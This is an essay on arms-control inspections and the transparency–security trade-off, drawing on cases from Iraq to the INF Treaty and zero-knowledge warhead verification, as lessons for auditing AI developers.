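Unannounced checks make it harder for a developer to time its work around an audit or prepare a special version for the test. They are easy for public products, because an evaluator can open an ordinary account, repeat some of the audit's tests and see whether the answers match. Researchers did much the same with Volkswagen when they tested its cars on the road. For internal systems, the FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce earlier findings or after a serious incident, but the developer would know that it was coming. An evaluator who already works inside the company could instead choose some of last week's training runs at random and ask to see their records that day.

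Random sampling is good at catching common practices but often misses rare ones. If a developer conceals 1 of its 100 training runs and an auditor inspects 10 at random from a complete list, the auditor has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance is zero if the list omits that run. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty when they try to show that a state has declared all its weapons.

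## Why have states refused inspections?

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also see things that would help their own side in a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. To prove it has no forbidden weapons, a state must let inspectors look in a great many places. Few states have agreed to this, and some that refused had nothing forbidden to find. Rivals still have good reason to want such proof, because if they agree to spend less on weapons, they can save money and stay as strong relative to each other. Such agreements are usually said to be rare because each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, because a state can dispel the fear by letting its rival look.

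### The transparency and security requirements

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between an arming state, which could build new weapons, and a monitoring state, which wants to know whether it is doing so. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly step such as imposing sanctions, building up its own arms or invading. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. The arming state then decides whether to invest in weapons, which costs money and has a small chance of success. The monitoring state may miss an investment, though it misses fewer if the arming state is open, and it never detects one that didn't happen.

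Without a deal, the arming state invests and stays closed. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that it stays closed because openness would help its rival in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the investment, which its rival already expects.

In a deal, the arming state promises not to build weapons, and the monitoring state offers it a better settlement in return. If the arming state stays closed, such a deal is possible only if

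δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapons, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an investment that hasn't yet produced them. k is the cost of the investment, and δ, which is slightly below 1, is the discount factor on the next period's payoffs. G is how much better off the arming state is with the weapons than if its rival catches it before it has them. S is the two states' total gain from the deal, and also the largest reward the monitoring state can offer and later withdraw.

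The right side of the formula is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the expected loss. A cheater loses its reward if the weapons appear, because its rival then knows about them, or if monitoring detects the attempt. With λ at 10% and τ at 30%, the cheater loses its reward in 10% + (30% × 90%) = 37% of attempts.

Coe and Vaynman call the need for good enough detection the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites sometimes meet it, and the states can then make a "closed deal" without inspections. Otherwise, the arming state has to open up to inspectors, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. The more inspectors see, the more the monitoring state could gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned, so inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would no longer keep the deal.

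No deal is possible if the transparency requirement calls for more openness than the security requirement allows. The arming state would cheat if inspections revealed too little, the monitoring state would use what it saw if they revealed too much, and neither can credibly promise otherwise. When both states can arm, a severe trade-off between transparency and security for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

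The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapons. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be in the same position as without a deal, because its rival would know at once and respond as quickly as it could. The deal therefore wouldn't weaken either side militarily and would save both the cost of arming.

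### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out most of the model. For simplicity, openness equals the chance of detection, so an inspection that is 30% open catches 30% of cheating.

A cheater gains 10 if nobody detects it and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance of detection, it expects

10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p,

which falls to zero when p is 25%. Openness must therefore reach 25%.

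The inspecting state gains 8 by keeping the deal, or 40 times the degree of openness by breaking it and exploiting what it sees. It therefore gains more by breaking the deal once openness passes 20%. At 25%, for instance, it would gain 10. But at 20% openness, the other state still expects to gain 2 by cheating, so no level of openness both deters cheating and gives the inspecting state reason to keep the deal.

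If the inspected state can shield half of its secrets, the inspecting state gains only 20 times the degree of openness, and it keeps the deal as long as openness is no higher than 40%. Any level of openness from 25% to 40% works, even though neither state has become more trustworthy. A larger punishment for cheating or a more valuable deal could also help. If satellites alone caught a quarter of all cheating, the states wouldn't need inspections.

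### What makes the trade-off severe

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors have to search intrusively for small items that a state can make quickly at many sites, especially if the items resemble civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and they produce the material slowly. Turning the material into bombs takes little space, could happen at many military bases and looks much like testing conventional explosives, so inspectors would have to enter those bases.

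The trade-off also depends on what else is at the site. A military plant in a closed dictatorship may hold far more secrets useful to an enemy than a civilian factory in a country with a free press. Coe and Vaynman see this difference in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose bombing targets.

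### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq obstructed many of the UN inspections. After invading in 2003, the United States found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although Iraq planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

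Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States could not have relied on its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. The lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them because they knew Iraq was good at concealment.

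Thorough inspections could have settled the question of Iraq's weapons, but they would have endangered Saddam, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who searched them would also have learned how he protected himself. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam.

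The best-known rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, uses the FBI's interrogations of him after his capture to argue that a wish to deter Iran and other enemies could feasibly explain the gap between his claims and the facts.

If Saddam Hussein wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons, he would have had reason to obstruct searches wherever weapons might be, whereas if he feared a coup, he would mainly have protected his homes and bodyguards. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstructed visits involved palaces or the Special Security Office. This fits fear of a coup but isn't decisive, since the same office handled weapons secrets. Captured recordings are better evidence, because in them Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would threaten the regime's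 internal security. These private discussions deserve more weight than what Saddam later told his captors.

Coe and Vaynman go further and endorse another scholar's finding that no evidence supports the Iran explanation. That seems too strong given the interrogations, but deterring Iran looks like a secondary reason, at most, for obstructing inspectors.

Saddam may also have doubted that honesty would help him. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders faced continued sanctions whether they admitted more or kept denying. They also struggled to control their subordinates, so some of the obstruction may not have followed a single plan. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), blocking inspectors for an hour or two risked only continued sanctions and very limited strikes, and Saddam thought the Americans must already know the state of his programmes.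 If so, he would have seen little point in taking risks to convince them.

American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, as Grossman's sceptical buyers would have. The unravelling argument can lead to this mistake when someone stays silent for a reason the audience hasn't considered. Some intelligence analysts did suggest that Iraq was worried about the regime's security.

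Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That is less certain because UN inspectors did return to Iraq in November 2002, and the United States invaded the following March, before the inspectors had finished.

### Britain and France between the wars

In the 1920s and early 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to agree on armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each side could watch the others without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" if a rival started one, and France thought it hard to begin work on a large ship without the world knowing. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore had no inspections. Spies could miss small breaches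 of the tonnage limits, but the Admiralty considered these marginal.

Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. Conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men that it could call up quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. France insisted that any agreement on these forces include inspections, because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker.

Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The following year, the navy's political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers wanted to hide this from France as well as from potential enemies. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and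 ministers feared that the French would stop believing this promise once they saw Britain's stocks. The United States had a similar worry about Japan examining its defences in the Philippines.

The explanation depends on the assumption that inspections would otherwise have worked. Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War, which British and French officials considered effective. But Keiger (2006) compares it with the inspections in Iraq and argues that in both cases the inspectors lacked intelligence of their own, so the inspected state could defy them, and that each system lasted barely seven years. If he is right, a general agreement on armies might have failed even if Britain had had nothing embarrassing to hide.

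Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. The appendix by Coe and Vaynman reports little support for this in official records. Each country described the weapons it relied on as defensive, and negotiators never agreed on a definition.

### Open Skies and SALT I

Both superpowers recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report found that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections. The CIA also tried to estimate which side would gain more from "collateral" information, such as the quality of the other's weapons and training. In 1959 a Soviet disarmament proposal at the UN described the same trade-off.

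In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union refused, saying the flights would be used for spying. Many American officials in the mid-1950s believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers, and flights by American U-2 spy planes, which began in 1956, helped to show that it wasn't. The Soviet government may have refused partly to hide that it had fewer bombers than the Americans feared, but this is an inference, because Coe and Vaynman mention only the complaint about spying. A US government paper from 1963 identified a different military concern, that access to Soviet territory would reveal more targets for an American attack.

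In the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted inspections in a region where it had few military secrets to protect, so it didn't oppose inspections on principle. Coe and Vaynman find that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. In such cases, who offered and who refused is weak evidence of which side had more to hide.

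In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately disliked them too, since inspectors might have learned about the design of American warheads, but the officials thought they couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union was complying without them.

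The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. By then the United States could count Soviet missile silos and submarines by satellite, and it dropped its demand for inspections. Neither country could count the other's missiles this way, so they agreed to limit launchers, which each could count without the other's help.

Satellites had improved, but the balance of weapons had also changed. According to the appendix, the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles, so it had less reason to reject a limit of any kind. The comparison therefore can't show how much the better satellites mattered on their own, though the switch from missiles to launchers is hard to explain without them.

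### The two rounds of INF talks

Satellites were much less useful against intermediate-range missiles, which both sides were deploying in the 1980s. These missiles were smaller than those in silos, and their launchers could move at night. In the talks of 1980–83 on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. It made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same factory as the SS-25, which the treaty would allow, so inspectors would have learned about both.

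As agreement came closer, the United States found that it couldn't accept its own inspection proposal, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. Officials mocked it as the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested having no on-site inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for continuous access to only one Soviet missile factory. They also offered a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing details of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some cheating might escape detection. With fewer secrets exposed, the two sides found a level of openness they could both accept, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

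Soviet leaders had also reassessed the risk. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort "to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman argue that these weaknesses threatened the generals' careers more than the country's safety. Inspections were even likely to give Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, more control over his own military industry. By April 1987 he was proposing more intrusive inspections than the United States would accept.

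### Which strengths states reveal

Unlike Britain and the Soviet generals, who wanted to hide weakness, the Americans in the INF talks wanted to hide strength. The reason for hiding strength is less obvious, since a weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines military capabilities that may stop working once an opponent learns about them. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a secret method of disabling the enemy's missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw.

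A state can keep a military capability secret, but then it loses the deterrent effect. It can claim to have the capability without giving details, but the enemy may not believe the claim. If the state proves the claim, the enemy may find a countermeasure. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the enemy can respond effectively.

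| | Enemy could counter it easily | Enemy would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| State has no good substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| State has other ways to do the same job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command systems, belongs in the top left cell. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited, so the United States kept quiet. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States made Soviet radio messages public. This case belongs in the bottom right cell because the United States had other sources and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow to change how they communicated.

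A state may hide a capability at one time and reveal it at another. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a war and expected that the Soviet Union could easily make its submarines quieter. A spy ring in the US Navy eventually gave the secret away, and the Soviet Union moved its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track them and believed the Soviet Union would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, so admirals spoke about the tracking much more openly. Long explains in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that the aim was to convince the Soviet Union it could not win the competition.

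Long thinks revealing a military capability is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival spends money on. In a major war, a state just uses the capabilities it has. In a crisis, a rival may back down, fix the weakness it has learned about and return to the dispute two years later. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a later study by Jensen, finds more use for revelation in a crisis than Long does, including to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

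A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) gives the example of letting rivals know that a missile can hit ships at a certain distance but keeping its technical details secret. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective but fed it false information about the technology.

A state that publicizes its weapons chooses what to show and when. Inspectors may see capabilities it has decided to conceal, including those an enemy could counter most easily. A strong state may therefore boast about its weapons in public and still refuse inspections.

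### Is domestic politics the real obstacle?

Earlier scholars knew that governments worried about spying, but many considered domestic politics the greater obstacle to arms control. In the United States, hawks demanded more monitoring than the Soviet Union would accept, while doves were content with less. Coe and Vaynman reply that the two groups disagreed about how likely and how serious Soviet cheating would be. If inspections had carried no security risk, both governments could have adopted whatever level of monitoring the most sceptical group demanded. In their view, the trade-off between monitoring and security made the domestic argument hard to settle.

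Inspections are a good answer to hawks who would support a treaty they could verify, but not to people who oppose any treaty. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects that a significant group in Congress would oppose almost any new agreement because of what the United States would concede in return. He also argues that inspection problems matter only once governments want a deal, and that today's leaders don't see the lack of one as harmful enough. A government that appears eager for an agreement may also have to make concessions in other disputes to get it.

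The two explanations can be hard to separate, as in the INF talks. Soviet generals resisted inspections partly to protect themselves, and the policy changed after political leaders overruled them. Coe and Vaynman interpret this change as a new, lower estimate of the security risk. But Gorbachev also wanted an agreement for other reasons, and a leader who wants a deal may be more willing to believe that inspections are safe.

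## How have arms inspections protected secrets?

If Coe and Vaynman are right, a state will accept inspections more readily when it can keep its unrelated secrets. To protect those secrets, some agreements let the state cover parts of a site that inspectors enter, while others keep inspectors at the gate. Researchers have also designed machines that examine a weapon and report only whether it passed.

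### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects the plants that members declare. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any facility, declared or undeclared.

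The rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accusing state names the site and describes its suspicion. The OPCW then picks a team with no members from either country, though the accuser may send an observer. For a site that the inspected state hasn't declared, the time limits are:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the inspected state which site it will visit | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
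| The state accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests a wider one | 24 hours after the team's arrival |
| The team reaches the boundary | 36 hours after arrival |
| The team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours of inspection, unless the state agrees to more |
| The state receives a draft report | 20 days after the inspection |

A state that gets the minimum notice can therefore keep inspectors out for up to five days after it learns where they are going. Most of that time is for negotiating the site's boundary. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples from a strip just outside the site. They are not allowed to search people who leave or their private cars. Someone could carry out documents or a small flask during the delay, but moving tonnes of chemicals unnoticed would be much harder.

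Once the team is inside, the two sides negotiate what it may see, an arrangement called managed access. The state can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all, and in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's lists, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a legal product.

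In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated confidential information out of the final report, but the OPCW decides. The inspectors must also state in the report how much access they got and whether it was enough to do their job.

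Each of these protections creates a blind spot. Inspectors who sample buildings may miss the one that matters, and a test for listed chemicals will miss an unlisted agent. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, were not listed until 2020.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for less formal missions, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A government may hesitate to accuse another state publicly because this could reveal its intelligence sources or lead to a challenge in return. It may also fear that inspectors will find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state.

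Long disuse has left many members unprepared for a challenge inspection. The OPCW reported that 51 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use. In November 2026 its head asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December because members had not paid about a quarter of the year's budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Managed access helped make the right to challenge acceptable on paper, but nobody knows how well a challenge inspection would work against a state determined to hide something.

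### Watching the factory gate

The INF Treaty protected secrets at a Soviet missile factory by keeping American inspectors outside it. The factory, in Votkinsk, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. From July 1988, each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

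Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the plant had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors at the gate could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had to let it pass if it was too small or too light to hold such a missile. If a large vehicle was said to carry something else, they could look inside for large containers, and the plant had to show that these didn't hold a missile. If the vehicle did carry a missile, they could measure its canister and scan the contents. They could also have eight canisters opened each year.

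The checks could be this narrow because the Americans could tell the two missiles apart by the dimensions of what was in the canister, without learning how the missile worked. The first stages looked alike, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimetres longer.

Eight openings a year could easily miss a single violation, as could random checks of a developer's training runs. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, the Americans would have a 67% chance of finding at least one SS-20 if ten were among them, but only a 10% chance if there was just one. The scanner was supposed to catch more by checking every missile.

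The scanner, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. The Soviets wanted to be sure it recorded no more of the missile than was needed to establish its size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). In March 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. One missile waited in its railcar for more than a week. Soviet officials let the Americans open the first canister, but took that missile and two others away unscanned. The US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out changes to the procedure. The machine was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

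The problem came back in December 1993, when Russia refused to allow full checks on what it called a training model of a new long-range missile. Russia and the United States eventually agreed to "selective imaging" of canisters. Schneider (2014), in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, sees this as an American surrender of treaty rights. It could also have been sensible protection for a new design that the treaty allowed. Either way, an agreed limit on imaging has to be renegotiated when the permitted weapon changes.

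Inspectors at a factory gate cannot check weapons that never pass through it. In the same month as the CargoScan dispute, news broke that East Germany had secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. Monitoring under the treaty ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). In January 2014 the United States told its allies that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Even if monitoring had continued, inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen a missile assembled elsewhere.

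### Warhead checks that answer yes or no

Checking an object's size is of little help when a treaty requires a state to dismantle nuclear warheads, because the state could hand over a convincing dummy and keep the warhead. Inspectors could expose the dummy by measuring the object's radiation, but a detailed measurement of a real warhead would reveal its design.

One solution is an information barrier, a closed instrument that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, developed such instruments. The criteria included whether a container held plutonium, whether it was of weapons quality, and whether it exceeded an agreed amount. The three parties demonstrated prototypes but never used them in a real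 inspection.

The difficulty is that both sides must trust the same box. The warhead's owner wants proof that the box can't store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector wants proof that nobody has rigged it to show a green light, so each would like to be the last to handle it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and could reduce confidence in future agreements. The criteria are also loose enough that a lump of weapons-quality plutonium in a container could turn the light green.

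In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three scientists proposed verifying warheads without measuring the secret at all. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An example with marbles shows how this works. A host has two closed cups, each holding 60 marbles, and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing them. The host secretly puts 40 marbles into each of two jars. The inspector decides which cup goes into which jar, the host pours, and the inspector counts 100 marbles in each jar. The inspector now has evidence that the cups matched but can't tell whether each held 60 marbles or 16.

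Suppose the second cup holds only 50. The host could put 40 marbles in one jar and 50 in the other, and both totals would be 100 if the inspector happened to pair each cup with the jar prepared for it. The other pairing would give totals of 110 and 90. The host would escape detection half the time in one round, a quarter of the time in two, and about 3% of the time in five.

In the warhead version, the two cups are a reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine, and the object to be tested. The procedure, which Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out in diagrams, runs as follows:

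1. The host secretly loads sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead's image. The detectors contain a gel in which neutrons leave bubbles, so they have no electronics for either side to tamper with.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind which object.
3. A beam of high-energy neutrons passes through each object and adds its image to the negative already in the detectors.
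4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, the image and the negative cancel out, and every detector shows the same total apart from random variation.

Suppose a detector should end up with 5,000 bubbles. If the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to create 3,000, the host preloads about 2,000. If a fake lets through enough to create 3,400, the total is about 5,400. A count of 5,000 typically varies randomly by about 71 (its square root), so an excess of 400 stands out clearly.

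The random variation doesn't give the design away either. If the preloaded bubble counts also follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for such counts, the total varies like any count averaging 5,000, no matter how many bubbles came from the preload and how many from the beam. But the host's secrets are protected only if the objects match and are lined up correctly. Otherwise part of the image shows through, so a host that cheats risks exposing its secrets as well as the fraud.

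The 2014 results were computer simulations, which showed that the method could distinguish a complete object from one with material removed. A team led by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton later compared real objects without revealing sensitive information about them, though these were arrangements of metal cubes rather than warheads, as reported in Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also examined the idea in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. In 2015 the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* noted that there had been little progress since the original paper, and not much need for any. No treaty has yet used the method.

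Even a perfect version of this test would prove only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, every identical fake will pass, so inspectors would need a good reason to trust it, such as having picked it at random from missiles on active duty. Neutrons of this energy also pass through different isotopes of uranium in nearly the same way, so inspectors would need another test to detect a dummy with the right shape but the wrong kind of uranium. Comparing warheads wouldn't reveal how many more the host has elsewhere.

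### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add them. By 2001 the draft required states to declare certain biodefence and industrial sites, and provided for visits to those sites, investigations of suspected violations, and managed access. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would not catch cheaters and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

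The worry about business secrets had some basis. Drug companies depend on particular microbe strains and methods of growing them, and a sample of a living strain can be worth more than a sample of a chemical because whoever takes it can grow more. The American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits. But the US chemical industry had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it also had trade secrets, and European governments with large drug industries backed the biological protocol. Commercial secrecy therefore can't explain the American decision by itself.

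Biodefence was more sensitive, because inspectors at a laboratory studying anthrax defences could learn which attacks those defences couldn't yet stop. They might also see work that was hard to tell from a weapons programme. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American projects that included copying a Soviet germ bomb and building a small production plant from commercial equipment. US officials called the projects defensive and legal, but would have found them awkward to explain to foreign inspectors.

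The argument about detection was at least as strong. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. A state needs only a small starting culture and can clean the equipment before inspectors arrive, so a visit that found nothing would prove little. Managed access would have made detection even harder.

Other disputes had little to do with secrets. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment, and the United States refused. The Bush administration was also sceptical of treaties in general. In the same year, it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. Concern about secrets clearly counted against the protocol, but the United States might have accepted some risk to its secrets if it had expected the inspections to work. An administration less hostile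 to treaties might also have kept negotiating.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Checking a declared missile or warhead is easier than showing that a state has declared all of them. In the early 1990s, South Africa and North Korea each gave the IAEA a list of their nuclear material, and inspectors had to work out whether each list was complete.

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in March 1993. His government had already destroyed the design documents, which would have looked suspicious in a less cooperative country. But it gave the IAEA years of operating records from the plant that had enriched uranium for the bombs, let inspectors talk to people from the programme, and invited them to visit sites it had not declared. Inspectors also watched it fill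 in two shafts that had been dug for nuclear tests.

The inspectors tried to reconstruct how much bomb material the plant could have made. All the uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, that enters a plant must end up in either the product or the waste, so the amounts going in and coming out should match. But measurement errors can hide missing material. If 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 went through a plant and the records are accurate to within 3%, 30 kilograms could be missing unnoticed, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. The first calculations for South Africa showed apparent discrepancies. After further work on the records, the IAEA judged the declared amounts consistent with what the plant could have produced, and it found no sign that the list was incomplete. These findings fell short of proof, but they persuaded most governments.

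In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors checked the date by measuring americium, an element that separation removes from plutonium. Americium builds up again as one plutonium isotope decays. About 5% of that isotope decays within one year and 9% within two, so the ratio of americium to the isotope shows when the separation took place. Samples from the plant indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991, and the plutonium in the waste didn't match the plutonium North Korea had presented.

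American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and objected to the use of American intelligence. The next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June but never allowed the special inspections. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The missing plutonium might have amounted to a few grams or to enough for one or two bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

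Managed access would probably not have solved this dispute, because it protects secrets unrelated to compliance. If North Korea was hiding plutonium, any waste sample good enough to settle the question would have exposed the secret. South Africa, by contrast, had given up its bombs and had little left to protect, and its government wanted to end the country's isolation. Its openness therefore came partly from having already decided to disarm, so other states can't simply copy it.

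Iraq also obstructed inspectors, and it turned out to have no forbidden weapons. American officials had relied largely on the obstruction as evidence of weapons, whereas in 1993 the IAEA had physical evidence that North Korea's account was false before North Korea refused.

Syria shows that a government can leave a weapons declaration incomplete for more than a decade. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped destroy. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration and spent more than a decade asking about them. The government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors visited a military base in January 2026 to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. They had learned of the items from experts who had worked for the former government. In March a UN official told the Security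 Council that more than a hundred undeclared sites may have been involved in that government's programme, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

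## Which arms-control lessons fit AI developers?

States refused arms inspections mainly because the inspections would have given information to a possible enemy. An AI developer worries more about competitors, thieves and lawsuits, and its government can pass laws it must obey. Some lessons from arms control therefore apply to AI developers better than others.

### The inspector is seldom the rival

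In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that inspects is also the one that would exploit what it sees. METR and Apollo Research don't sell AI models, so they can't directly use a developer's training methods against it. The danger is that the information reaches a competitor.

In the earlier invented example, an inspecting state gained 8 by keeping the deal or 40 times the degree of openness by breaking it, so it would break any deal that was more than 20% open. Suppose that independent evaluators do the inspecting instead, and only a tenth of what they see reaches the rival. Even with full openness, the rival would then gain only 4 by breaking the deal, so it does better by keeping it and gaining 8.

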